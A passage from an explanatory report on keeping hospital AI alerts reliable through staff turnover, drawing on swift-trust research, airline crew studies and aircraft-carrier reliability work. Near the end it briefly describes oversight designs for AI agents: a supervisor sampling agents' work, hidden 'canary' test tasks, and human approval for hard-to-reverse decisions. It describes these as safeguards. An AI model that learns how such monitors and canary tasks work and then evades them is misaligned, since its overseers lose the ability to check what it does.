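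A nurse leaving the hospital could hand over the alert in a similar format, listing its known faults, the corrections the nurse makes by hand, any open requests to the vendor and the signs that something has gone wrong. But the nurse may be hard to reach after moving away, whereas a physician who forgets to mention something at the end of a shift is usually back within a day or two. People also leave out things they do from habit, so it would help if the successor watched the nurse work for a few shifts and asked about every alert the nurse dismissed.

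### How far the findings apply to AI tools

None of these studies measured how much people relied on an AI system, so applying this research on teams to AI tools is an inference. Little direct evidence exists on what happens to an AI or decision-support tool after its local champion leaves. The published accounts of Sepsis Watch and TREWS, for example, did not cover it.

The inference is stronger for support work than for vouching. Checking an alert's warnings is skilled work, and there is no obvious reason a hospital would lose less when the person doing it leaves than when any other skilled worker does. Colleagues may use the alert less after someone who vouched for it leaves, but that could be because nobody trains new staff or reminds them to open the app, rather than because they trust it less.

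### A successor who discounts the endorsement

The earlier endorsement model treats a colleague's word as n₀ imagined trials. Under this model, a change of staff can alter reliance even when the tool and the evidence stay the same. The departed nurse said that the alert was right 95 percent of the time. A colleague who stayed and knew the nurse well counts this as 50 trials, while a successor who never met the nurse counts it as 10. Both then look at the same checks, in which the alert is right four times in five.

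| Shared checks | Correct | Incumbent's estimate | Successor's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.907 | 0.850 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.875 | 0.825 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 160 | 0.830 | 0.807 | 2.3 |
| 450 | 360 | 0.815 | 0.803 | 1.2 |

They agree at first because both have only the nurse's word. The gap between them is widest after about 22 checks, then shrinks as the shared record outweighs the endorsement. Staff on a unit that has just changed members may therefore disagree about its alert for a while, even if everyone is being reasonable.

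The successor is closer to the truth in this example only because the nurse was too optimistic. If the nurse had followed up 50 comparable alerts, the successor would be discarding good evidence. With a log of those 50 cases, the successor could count the results without having to decide how far to trust a stranger. But if the log stays in the nurse's own notebook, the successor has to start again.

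### When the person who left was correcting the tool

So far, the departure has changed only what people believe. Now suppose that the alert's raw output is right 80 percent of the time and that the nurse caught and corrected half of its errors before anyone else saw them. If a is the tool's own accuracy and c is the share of its errors that someone catches, the accuracy of what colleagues receive is

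a + (1 − a) · c

If the tool is right 80 percent of the time (a = 0.8) and the nurse corrects half of its errors (c = 0.5), the output colleagues receive is right 90 percent of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90). When the nurse leaves and nobody takes over the checking, c falls to zero and the output is right only 80 percent of the time. Twice as many errors reach colleagues, although the software is the same.

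The old record now misleads them because it describes the alert and the nurse together. Say they had checked 200 of the outputs they received and found 180 correct. After the nurse leaves, they check 20 more and find 16 correct. If they add these to the old record, they get 196 out of 220, or 0.89, and conclude that almost nothing has changed. The larger the old record, the longer this mistake will last, whereas in the previous example more evidence brought the incumbent and the successor closer to the truth.

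They should start a new record, but 20 checks are too few to show whether the alert has become less accurate. An alert that was still right 90 percent of the time would produce four or more errors in 20 checks about 13 percent of the time. If they check 50 alerts and find 40 correct, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 89 percent, which just excludes the old rate of 90 percent.

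The unit could have avoided the wait by recording the raw output as well as the corrections. For the same 200 outputs, that log would show 160 that were right to begin with, 20 that the nurse corrected and 20 errors that got through. Readers could see before the nurse's last day that 20 more errors in every 200 outputs would reach the staff unless someone took over. If the nurse has given notice and no such log exists, the remaining weeks are a good time to start one.

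The formula also shows why such a colleague remains important even when the tool is good. If the alert were right 98 percent of the time and the nurse still caught half its errors, losing the nurse would lower accuracy only from 99 to 98 percent, but it would double the number of errors. Whether that matters depends on how much harm each error does.

### Which departures call for a new test

A hospital should retest an AI alert when it loses someone who checked or corrected the output. The test should cover what staff receive after the departure, including any checking the successor does. Until there are enough results, staff should double-check warnings where a mistake would be serious. The same applies when it is unclear what the person did. Colleagues often do not know who has been correcting a tool, so the hospital should ask before assuming that nobody has. It doesn't need to retest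 when the person who left only recommended the alert, or was an engineer who had finished the version in use.

The hospital should test the model itself if many of the staff whose notes or orders feed it are replaced within a few months, even if someone still checks every warning. One new nurse is unlikely to make much difference to a model that uses notes from 40 nurses.

When the person who tuned or repaired the alert leaves, its output may stay just as accurate for months. The hospital needs to replace that person straight away, but it can usually wait to retest the alert until someone next changes the software or the data feeding it. If the hospital cannot find a replacement, it should test the alert at regular intervals, since nobody is watching for a gradual decline.

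## Temporary teams and trust between strangers

A nurse who joins a hospital unit has to rely on new colleagues from the first shift, before finding out which of them are careful. Film crews and airline crews do this repeatedly. Members of these temporary teams develop swift trust, which means they trust each other at once on the basis of roles and categories. If strangers can work well together this way, a change of staff need not do much harm. But a newcomer may trust an AI tool that the unit already uses just as quickly.

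### What stands in for acquaintance

Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996) introduced the idea in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*. TheorizeIt (2019), a wiki about theories used in information systems research, quotes their definition of temporary groups, which have a "finite life span", a fairly clear shared goal and work that requires close coordination. Such groups need trust before they have had time to build it, so their members have to judge each other from whatever information is available.

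Much of what strangers on a temporary team know about each other concerns their roles. A camera operator who has never met the lighting technician still knows what lighting technicians do and roughly how they train. Meyerson and colleagues expected trust to form faster when people deal with each other through their roles, and more slowly when it is unclear who does what. The reputation of whoever assembled the team also helps, because a producer who usually hires good people has probably done so again. In a small industry, news of bad work spreads, so a technician who wants another job has a reason to do this one well.

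*Gaffers, gofers, and grips*, a study of film projects, argues that temporary organizations are more stable than they look. Roles organize the day's work on a set and carry over from one production to the next. Crew members teach each other the details of these roles on the job, partly by thanking one another enthusiastically for doing what their roles require. A new crew therefore starts with a good deal of shared knowledge, even if its members have never met.

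Swift trust is fragile because people can infer from a role how a typical technician works, but little about the particular technician in front of them. In the earlier endorsement model, an expectation that has only as much weight as a few trials falls sharply after one failure. Someone who has watched the technician do fifty jobs well would react less to the same mistake.

### Tests on student teams

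In *Is Anybody Out There?* (1998), Jarvenpaa, Knoll and Leidner studied 75 teams of four to six people who lived in different countries and worked together for eight weeks. Two weeks of trust-building exercises affected how team members saw each other. Jarvenpaa and Leidner's *Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams* (1999) then used case studies to examine teams that could communicate only by computer. It concludes that such teams may experience a form of swift trust that is "very fragile and temporal". Case studies can describe how trust rose and fell in particular teams, but they can't establish what caused the changes.

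Robert, Dennis and Hung (2009), in *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust*, separated early trust from later trust. They gave 203 business students a sham test of how they perceived optical illusions and told all of them that they were "grounding oriented". The students then read about three fictional teammates, of whom only Tom had the same label. They rated how much they trusted each one, read a transcript of the three working together, and rated them again. In the transcript, Tom was kind but not very capable or dependable, Jane kept her promises but made errors, and Peter was skilled but late and indifferent to the others.

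The table shows how strongly each factor predicted trust. A value of 0.42 means that trust was 0.42 standard deviations higher when the factor was one standard deviation higher and the others stayed the same.

| Factor | Before the transcript | After the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Student's general tendency to trust people | 0.32 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Student's bias towards people with the same label | 0.13 | 0.03 (not significant) |
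| Teammate's perceived ability | not measured | 0.42 |
| Teammate's perceived integrity | not measured | 0.30 |
| Teammate's perceived benevolence | not measured | 0.14 |

Once students had seen how their teammates behaved, they based their trust largely on that behaviour rather than on the label. But students who were more willing to give a teammate responsibility at the start were still somewhat more willing afterwards (0.22). Robert and colleagues think first impressions affected how students interpreted the behaviour. Some students may instead have rated everyone generously both times. That habit could also explain part of the link with the label, because the analysis pooled ratings of all three teammates even though only Tom shared the label.

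The experiment also compressed two weeks of teamwork into a few minutes of reading, so it cannot show how many shifts a real newcomer would need before colleagues' behaviour mattered more than their job titles.

Early trust may help a team partly by helping members agree on how to check each other's work. Crisp and Jarvenpaa (2013), in *Swift trust in global virtual teams*, found that early trust improved performance through norms of action, which teams set and then monitored. This complicates Ferrario's view that reduced monitoring is a sign of trust. Members of a new team may be more willing to propose checks if they expect the others to take them well. *Toward Contextualized Theories of Trust*, another study of global teams, argues that the effects of trust depend on the situation and are not always beneficial.

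### Airline crews who have just met

Airline captains often fly with first officers they have never met. Each knows the other's job in detail. One pilot handles the controls while the other runs the checklists, calls out instrument readings and challenges mistakes. They usually swap roles on the next flight. Both have also passed regular skills tests.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, looked at whether crews who were new to each other were less safe. Its *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 to which the crew's actions had contributed. The captain and first officer were on their first day flying together in 11 of the 15 accidents for which this was known, and on their first flight together in 7 of the 16 with information about individual flights.

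These figures mean little without a base rate. If new pairs flew three quarters of all flights, we would expect them to have about 11 of the 15 accidents. The NTSB therefore asked four airlines how long their crews stayed together in a randomly chosen month of 1993. If crews stay together for an average of n days, about one crew in n is on its first day.

| | First day together | First flight together |
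|---|---|---|
| Crews in the accidents | 73% | 44% |
| Major airline 1 | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Major airline 2 | not available | 3.9% |
| Small passenger airline | 30.3% | 10.5% |
| Small cargo airline | not available | 7.1% |

One can turn these shares into a comparison of accident rates. If first-day crews have a share a of the accidents and fly a share b of the flights, their accident rate is

[a / (1 − a)] / [b / (1 − b)]

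times that of other crews. With a at 11/15, the result is about 6 if b is 30.3 percent and about 38 if b is 6.8 percent. The range is so wide because the airlines scheduled their crews very differently, and the NTSB had no schedules from the years of the accidents.

The missing records are a more serious problem. Investigators may have been more likely to note that two pilots were new to each other than that they had flown together before. If none of the 22 accidents without information happened on a first day, the share falls to 11 of 37, or 30 percent. That is still over four times the figure for the first major airline, but no higher than the figure for the small passenger airline. On the same assumption, 7 of 37 accidents, or 19 percent, happened on a first flight. That is higher than all four airlines' figures, but if the true rate were 10.5 percent, chance would produce seven or more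 such accidents about 9 percent of the time.

New pairs may also have more accidents because their pilots are less experienced. At least 17 of the first officers in the accidents were in their first year in the job. An airline that is hiring quickly will have many inexperienced pilots and many new pairs. The NTSB could not tell whether these first officers were unusually inexperienced, because experience varied so much between airlines.

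Even if accidents were much more likely when the pilots were strangers, such flights would still be very safe. The NTSB calculated that the average passenger boarding a US airliner in the late 1980s had a 99.999982 percent chance of surviving the flight. Standard roles and procedures evidently provide most of the safety that pilots would gain from knowing each other, but they don't guarantee that pilots will speak up. In 31 of the 37 accidents, a crew member failed to notice or challenge a colleague's error, although the job required it. The review does not report whether this was more common among new pairs.

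### Simulator tests of familiar crews

Simulators avoid the base-rate problem because every crew flies the same flight. Foushee, Lauber and colleagues (1986), in *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3*, set out to study fatigue for the US space agency, NASA. They put 20 airline crews through a simulated flight with an unexpected mechanical fault. Half had finished three days of intensive flying a few hours earlier, and half had been off duty for at least three days. The crews who had just been flying were more tired, but an expert observer generally rated their performance higher, and they communicated more.

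The blog Isegoria quotes the researchers as explaining that most of the tired crews had just spent three days working as a team, while most of the rested crews had not recently flown together. When the researchers reanalysed the data, recent flying together mattered far more than fatigue. The NTSB adds that the familiar crews made fewer serious errors. But pilots who have flown for three days are also in better practice than pilots coming back from a break. With only 20 crews, and with familiarity and recent flying so closely linked, their effects are hard to separate.

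Barker, Clothier and colleagues (1996), in *Crew resource management*, found some evidence in the other direction. They compared nine US Air Force tanker crews whose members always flew together with eight recently formed crews. On a simulated mission with an emergency, the permanent crews made an average of 4.4 minor errors and the recently formed crews made 2.6. The two groups did not differ in major errors or in how well they worked together. Barker and colleagues suggest that performance may decline when crew members become too familiar with each other.

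Both results could be right, since a few days together may teach people how to coordinate, while years together may lead them to stop checking. If so, a hospital might benefit from pairing a new nurse with an experienced one for the first few shifts and letting the newcomer question habits that everyone else has stopped noticing. However, both experiments were small, and Thomas and Petrilli (2006) noted in *Crew Familiarity* that there was still little evidence about how familiarity affects safety.

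### A newcomer who inherits a tool

A new nurse can come to trust an AI alert in two steps. The nurse first trusts the other nurses because they are qualified and the hospital has a good name, then sees them act on the alert and does the same. Robert and colleagues mention, but did not test, a similar process in which people "roll over" their trust from someone they know to someone they don't. The new nurse, however, hardly knows the other nurses either. In Erengin, Briker and de Jong's experiment, too, people took their view of an AI partly from a teammate they found trustworthy.

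The first step is reasonable, but the second is weaker than it looks. A nursing licence is good evidence that someone can care for patients, but it is not evidence that they have ever checked the alert. The newcomer may also count the same evidence several times. Suppose five colleagues use the alert, and the newcomer treats each one's confidence that it is right 95 percent of the time as worth 20 trials, or 100 in all. If the newcomer then checks 20 alerts and finds 16 correct, the estimate is (95 + 16) / 120, or 0.925. But if the other four copied the first, the five opinions together are worth only 20 trials, and the estimate should be (19 + 16) / 40, or 0.875.

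The newcomer will correct misplaced trust in colleagues sooner than misplaced trust in the tool. Within a few weeks the newcomer will have seen which nurses are careful, but can't see how often the alert is right unless someone reports what happened to the patients. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants who got no such feedback followed a bad adviser about as readily as a good one. Every sign that a colleague is a good nurse may also make the newcomer more confident in the alert, although it isn't evidence about the alert.

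During training, the unit could show newcomers the alert's track record and tell them who has checked the alert and who only uses it. If questioning a warning is a routine step in the procedure, a new nurse can do it without seeming to distrust anyone.

### Swift trust in robots and AI systems

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) extend the theory to teams that include robots. They consider emergencies, such as searches of dangerous buildings, where rescuers may have to work with an unfamiliar type of robot. They suggest that rescuers may judge the robot by their earlier dealings with whoever provided it, such as the fire service or a branch of the military. This would be trust transfer from the deployer, and it could lead rescuers to trust the robot too much or too little. For example, a well-run fire service can still buy a poor robot.

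Webb and Hunt propose surveying the team's trust before a mission, explaining how the robot makes decisions, and agreeing in advance when people should take over. During the mission, a system would estimate trust from signs such as how closely people and robots coordinate their movements. If trust were too low for a task, the team could try to raise it or give the human more control. Giving the human more control seems safer when nobody knows the robot's record, because it reduces the harm the robot could do and doesn't require persuading anyone that the robot is reliable.

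The proposal draws on an experiment that Milivojevic and colleagues published in 2024, in which one person worked with two robots. Most of the rest of the proposal is a plan for future work. Webb and Hunt acknowledge that several of its elements probably would not be feasible in a hastily formed team, which is where swift trust matters most.

*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework but reports no experiment. The AI system would infer an operator's stress and workload from brain activity, heart signals and eye movements, and adapt its explanations with the aim of matching the operator's trust to the system's performance. Yet one suggested response to poor performance is to give corrective or reassuring explanations and reinforce the system's apparent competence. Corrections could help the operator, but reassurance would encourage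 them to rely on the system when they should rely on it less.

Field evidence is scarce in this area more generally. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, which found that most took place in laboratories.

### What the category "AI" is worth

A tool has no professional standing to lose. A film technician who does careless work may not get another job, and a pilot who fails a test cannot fly until they pass. These consequences give strangers some reason to expect good work from each other. If an alert fails, only people can suffer for it, such as its developer or the colleague who recommended it. Once that colleague has left, a newcomer may find nobody on the unit whose reputation depends on the alert.

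The category "AI" also says much less about a tool than the category "airline captain" says about a pilot. The endorsement model can express this difference. Suppose members of a category are right a share m of the time on average, and their individual accuracy varies around that average with a standard deviation of s. If it follows a beta distribution, knowing only the category is worth

n₀ = m(1 − m) / s² − 1

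trials. Take two categories whose members are right 80 percent of the time on average. If the standard deviation is 4 percentage points, the category is worth 99 trials, but if it is 20 points, the category is worth only 3. After 20 checks of one member, a person's own results should carry 17 percent of the weight in the first case and 87 percent in the second.

Tests limit how much airline captains vary in skill, and at the time of the NTSB's review captains had to pass one every six months. No similar requirement limits the variation among all the things people call AI, which include bird apps, chatbots and sepsis alerts. Even models from one company, Epic, differ in how well its accuracy figures hold up. Outside tests roughly confirmed the figure for its deterioration index but not for its end-of-life model. A newcomer would learn far more from hearing that the hospital had tested this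 version of the alert on its own patients within the past year than from hearing that the alert was AI or came from Epic.

Members of a human team can also make up for each other's mistakes. If a captain misreads an instrument, the first officer may read it correctly. But if an alert shows the wrong score, two nurses who consult it see the same error, so a second nurse helps only if that nurse also looks at the patient.

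## Aircraft carriers and reliability that outlasts its crew

Airline pilots who have just met can fly together safely partly because each has years of practice. Few people on the flight deck of a US Navy aircraft carrier have that much experience. One senior officer described the crew as 20-year-olds, half of whom had never seen an aeroplane up close, and most of them move on within a few years. Yet serious accidents are rare. Researchers call organizations that do dangerous work this safely high-reliability organizations. The carrier's methods might help a hospital keep an AI alert reliable after the staff who introduced it have left.

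### How a carrier replaces its crew

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes what Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts saw aboard two aircraft carriers that trained off California and crossed the Pacific. About half of a carrier's officers left each year, and almost the whole crew changed every forty months or so. The researchers had not expected the carriers to do so well, because the electricity utility and air traffic control operations they were also studying relied on long experience and stable teams.

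The crew could not have learned the work from manuals, which described individual tasks and listed actions that had caused trouble before but hardly explained how to fit the tasks together. Even ships of the same class differed, so crews had to work out by trial and error how to park aircraft on the deck. Written procedures protected the retail stores in Ton and Huckman's study from the effects of turnover, but carrier crews carried much of the knowledge in memory.

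Rochlin and colleagues explain how aircraft carriers stayed reliable as their crews changed. Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, often spent long careers in one specialty and moved between similar ships. Many officers and some of the crew had served on other carriers, though in other jobs. The Navy also replaced people continually, even at sea, so experienced sailors were always there to teach new ones.

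Suppose everyone stays for 40 months and arrivals are evenly spread. At any time, 15 percent of the crew (6/40) have been aboard for less than six months, and the other 85 percent can teach them. If the whole crew instead changed on one day every 40 months, the turnover rate would be the same, but for the first six months nobody would have that much experience of the ship.

Nearly everyone taught and learned at the same time. A typical lieutenant commander did one job while training junior officers and preparing for the next post. A new officer rarely had more than a few weeks to learn what was particular to the ship.

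Before the ship deployed, the crew also had to show that it could do the work. During this training period, called the workup, it spent many weeks handling single aircraft and many more handling them in growing numbers. When the Navy cut one carrier's workup by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw visibly higher risks to people and equipment. This evidence comes from one ship and rests on the observers' judgment, but it suggests that the crew's reliability depended on the training.

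Rochlin and colleagues even give turnover some of the credit for reliability. New officers questioned routines and old chiefs defended them, so the crew kept re-examining details that a settled team might have stopped noticing. Similarly, Air Force tanker crews made more minor errors when they always flew together. But people on the carriers often moved on before others had adopted their improvements. The researchers had no low-turnover carrier for comparison, so the Navy may simply have stayed reliable despite turnover.

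According to Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, a newcomer to such a crew has to learn to do their own part of the work, understand how it connects with what others do, and adjust it to the needs of the whole. Weick and Roberts call this "heedful interrelating" when people do it with care. By this standard, a nurse who knows just how to dismiss an alert has learned only part of the job. The nurse may not know that a colleague reads the dismissals to find faulty sensors, and so may not bother to give a reason.

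### Overlapping checks and the right to stop

Carrier landings show how the crew's checks overlap. Four engines control the gear that stops the plane, and the crew has to set each one for the plane's weight and speed. A wrong setting can pull off the plane's hook or let the plane roll into the sea. Separate teams in different compartments set the engines by hand, and people in two other places repeat the settings aloud. Up to a dozen people may be listening. Rochlin and colleagues found that the experienced ones listen mainly for departures from the routine.

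By April 1987, the carrier *Enterprise* had recorded 250,000 landings, which involved about a million engine settings, and no reported setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft. By the rule of three, the crew could be 95 percent confident that the rate of such errors was below about three in a million. Rochlin and colleagues put the rate for the whole fleet at about one in a million, based on the recollections of experienced crew members.

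The Navy did not record wrong settings that someone corrected in time, so we cannot tell from its records whether the teams rarely made mistakes or the listeners caught many of them. A hospital that logs only an alert's corrected output has the same gap.

The people closest to the work could act on what they knew without waiting for an order. Anyone on the flight deck, however junior, had the authority and the duty to suspend operations if they saw a danger. Superiors might criticize the decision later, but they did not punish mistaken stops and often publicly praised correct ones. Units also did much of the planning for the next day's flights by arguing with each other, and senior officers stepped in only at a rare impasse.

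### Trust that helps a check and trust that weakens it

A sailor who listens for wrong settings is useful only if they don't assume the team got them right. But someone who halts a landing has to trust the officers not to punish an honest mistake. Mitchell (2008) makes a similar distinction in *The necessity of trust and 'creative mistrust' for developing a safe culture*. "Creative mistrust", a term from the safety researcher Hale, means questioning equipment, procedures and colleagues' work. Mitchell argues that it also requires trust, because workers will challenge a colleague only if they expect the colleague to listen.

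Mitchell also surveyed 179 maintenance workers at a British transport organization. Those who trusted management less reported behaving more often in ways that could have caused an accident. Poor management could have produced both the distrust and the risky behaviour, so the survey does not show that one caused the other. Workers' willingness to report near misses was unrelated to trust but depended strongly on what they expected to happen afterwards, such as paperwork, discipline or no action at all. A hospital that wants nurses to report an alert's mistakes may therefore get more reports by using a short form and replying promptly than by trying to build trust.

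*The role of distrust in offshore safety performance* (Conchie and Donald, 2006) reports a survey of 203 British offshore gas workers in which distrust predicted safety performance better than trust did. Workers may be more careful around people they distrust, but they may also come to distrust the managers of a dangerous installation, so the finding does not show that distrust makes people safer. *The functions and development of safety-specific trust and distrust* (Conchie and Donald, 2008) notes that some studies had linked trust with bad outcomes and distrust with good ones, contrary to what some safety professionals assumed.

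Trust and distrust may not be opposites. *Explicit and implicit trust within safety culture* (2006) reports that indirect measures of the two rose together. A nurse could think highly of a colleague and still expect that colleague to miss something on a busy night.

Schöbel (2009), in *Trust in high-reliability organizations*, argues that trust can harm safety as well as help it, whether people trust each other or a system. The effect depends partly on whether the trust rests on shared values, on institutions or on the system's reliability. If a second nurse stops looking for errors because the first is so good, the second check adds nothing. This is what we would expect on Ferrario's view, in which trust shows up as reduced monitoring.

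In 2001, the Navy submarine USS *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese ship, killing nine people. According to the anaesthesia safety foundation APSF (2003), the sonar operator and a technician did not question their commanding officer's actions, although their jobs still required them to, and a reliable culture had broken down within hours.

A second checker can fail to help even when nobody defers to a superior. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks, some alone and some with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected to be judged only on the team's result made fewer checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. As a team, they did no better than one person. When participants with a partner expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone,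 and having a partner began to help.

Reduced effort can cancel the benefit of an extra checker, as it can when hospitals and vendors leave the testing to each other. A person who catches 90 percent of failures alone might catch 25 percent fewer, or 67.5 percent, when working with a partner. If their misses are unrelated, two such partners will together miss about 10.6 percent of failures (0.325²), slightly more than the 10 percent that one person working alone would miss.

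The experiment measured effort rather than trust, and its automation was not AI, but it is the closest evidence here to the case of two nurses watching one alert. It may also help explain the carriers' success, because crew members repeat settings aloud and others can hear who has made a mistake.

### Whether the carrier's methods work elsewhere

Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Better organization may have contributed to that fall, but technical changes such as the angled flight deck also did, and the figures aren't adjusted for how much the Navy flew. A good record also doesn't prove that the danger is under control.

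The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are "normal", meaning unavoidable, in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect each other too quickly for anyone to intervene. Safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. The political scientist Scott Sagan developed the argument with a history of near misses involving American nuclear weapons. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* attributes these problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence, but says the military did better than anyone should have expected.

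Defenders of high-reliability research reply that an organization can combine central and local control. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that members of such an organization share goals and a culture of safety set from above, so they can make quick decisions on the spot. This answers part of Perrow's worry, since people can act before a problem spreads, but it does not help when nobody understands what is going wrong.

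Sagan later argued, in *Problem of Redundancy Problem*, that adding guards might make nuclear plants less secure. Bunn replied, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, that extra guards could still bring a substantial benefit, and that Sagan's argument shows only that managers should think carefully about how many to add. The same is true of extra checks on an AI tool, which the automation experiment suggests are worth having if each checker remains answerable for the result.

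Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize both camps. Perrow's theory implies that aviation should have many accidents, but it has few. High-reliability researchers picked organizations with good records and studied what they did, without knowing whether less safe organizations did the same. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original studies also covered only parts of each organization. On a carrier, they covered flight operations but not supply or housing.

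Leveson and colleagues think the carriers had unusual advantages too. Their crews understood the technology almost completely, and it had changed slowly over 75 years. In peacetime they could delay a flight or divert an aircraft when conditions were bad, so few other goals competed with safety. Rochlin and colleagues saw more instability, and described how crews had to relearn much of their work when jets arrived. But those changes took years, while a vendor can replace an AI model overnight. Carrier methods should therefore transfer better to a fixed tool with a long record than to a chatbot whose maker updates it every few months.

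They also object that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software treated a normal signal from the landing legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as specified. Something similar could happen on a hospital unit if the alert goes silent while a nurse reviews a patient and colleagues take the silence to mean the patient is fine. Checking the accuracy of the alert's warnings would not reveal the problem.

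The right to stop also depends on local conditions. A junior sailor may abort a landing but may not order one, and aborting is nearly always safe because there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, pilots who aborted a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from another runway. Switching off a hospital alert is more like the airport case because it removes both the false alarms and the warnings that would have saved somebody.

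### Dietterich's argument about AI

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe condensed the research into five principles. Reliable organizations are preoccupied with failure and treat a long period without incidents as a reason to look harder for problems. They resist simple explanations, keep track of front-line work, practise recovering from surprises, and defer to whoever has the relevant expertise.

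Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applied an earlier version of this list to AI. Dietterich argues that where mistakes could be catastrophic, the people and the AI together have to work as a high-reliability organization. Developers should therefore build systems that look out for anomalies and near misses, and whose behaviour their users can predict. Organizations should not use AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability.

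Dietterich gives face recognition as an example. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events to catch 234 wanted people, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms, about 91 percent of all alarms. Officers at a public event might manage this by checking every match. An officer facing someone who may be armed has no time to check, so Dietterich doubts that any organization could safely put the same tool in a body camera. This conclusion holds even if carrier methods do not transfer to AI, because it depends only on how many alarms are false and how much time officers have to check them.

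Dietterich also proposes that AI should monitor the human team for complacency and overconfidence, and have the power to halt operations. This proposal is harder to accept because halting is not always safe, and staff who expect a machine to watch for trouble may check less themselves, as participants did when they had a partner.

Dietterich's closest real precedent is the Navy's Aegis cruisers, which carry an automated defence system. According to a book by Paul Scharre, the Navy adopted high-reliability practices on them after one, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. The Navy evidently thought the practices suited an automated weapon, but Dietterich does not compare mistakes before and after they were adopted.

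Recent work extends the idea from people who use AI to groups of AI agents. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes that engineers borrow from high-reliability organizations. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) has several agents answer and looks for a consensus, which it presents as a form of deference to expertise. The comparison is loose, because authority on a carrier goes to the person who knows most, whereas several agents that share a mistake can outvote the one that is right.

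*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026) describes a design closer to what a hospital could use. A supervisor samples the agents' work, and the system includes "canary" test tasks. Decisions that are hard to reverse need a reviewer and either an independent second approval or a human. But AI agents replace the crew in these designs, so even if the designs work well, they will not show how nurses behave when their colleagues leave.

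### An alert that keeps working through a complete change of staff

Suppose a hospital unit has 24 nurses and an alert whose warnings are right 90 percent of the time. Each month the longest-serving nurse leaves and a new one arrives, so after two years none of the original nurses remain. The unit has a named owner for the alert, a log of spot checks, a stop rule and a test for new users.

The owner keeps the log, deals with the vendor and answers reports of mistakes. A deputy spends a year learning the job and then takes it over, much as naval officers prepare for their next post. If either leaves early, the unit names a replacement at once, because people tend to leave around the same time. The argument for this arrangement is an analogy with aircraft carriers and other skilled work.

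Every month, nurses check 50 warnings that the owner picks at random. They record the alert's raw output, any correction a colleague made, and what happened to the patient. They also check some patients who set off no warning, to look for missed cases. Each entry carries the checker's name, and the owner tells checkers how they did. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* provides some experimental support for this part, although it was a laboratory study of conventional automation.

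Under the stop rule, the unit stops relying on the alert if 10 or more of the month's 50 warnings are wrong. The table shows how often that would happen if errors are independent.

| True share of warnings that are wrong | Chance of a stop in one month | Chance of a stop within three months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 2% | 7% |
| 15% | 21% | 50% |
| 20% | 56% | 91% |
| 30% | 96% | More than 99% |

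If the error rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent, the unit has only a 56 percent chance of stopping in the first month. A stricter rule would react faster but cause more needless stops. Even the current rule has about a 45 percent chance of causing at least one needless stop over two years, so a stop should lead to a review, not permanently end the alert's use.

Any nurse may also stop the alert at once for an obvious fault, such as frozen scores, and nobody punishes a mistaken stop. Leveson and colleagues' point about safe states means the unit needs a fallback, so it returns to checking every patient's vital signs on a fixed schedule until the owner finds the cause. The case for letting every nurse stop the alert comes from flight decks, and the practice would be worth testing on a ward.

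Before acting on alerts alone, a new nurse judges 20 past cases from the log, some of them false alarms, and learns the outcome after each. All the nurses repeat the exercise when the vendor changes the model. Jones and colleagues' experiments give some reason to expect this to help, since people who learned the right answers relied much less on a bad AI adviser. But the participants spent only a few minutes judging answers to quiz questions, and the comparison with a carrier's workup is again an analogy.

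After two years, the log holds 1,200 checked warnings. If a new nurse gives a departed colleague's praise the weight of 50 trials, that praise makes up 4 percent of the evidence (50 of 1,250). If the vendor replaced the model at the end of month 15, only the 450 checks since then describe the current version, and the old praise no longer applies. In either case, all the evidence about the alert remains after the last of the original nurses leaves.

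Routines can also outlast the reasons for them. *Organizing for Reliability* retells an army story about a gun drill with a step that nobody could explain until a veteran of the First World War recognized it as holding the horses. A note about a faulty sensor could outlast the sensor in the same way. If the log gives the reason for each rule, a nurse who arrives in the third year can ask whether that reason still applies.
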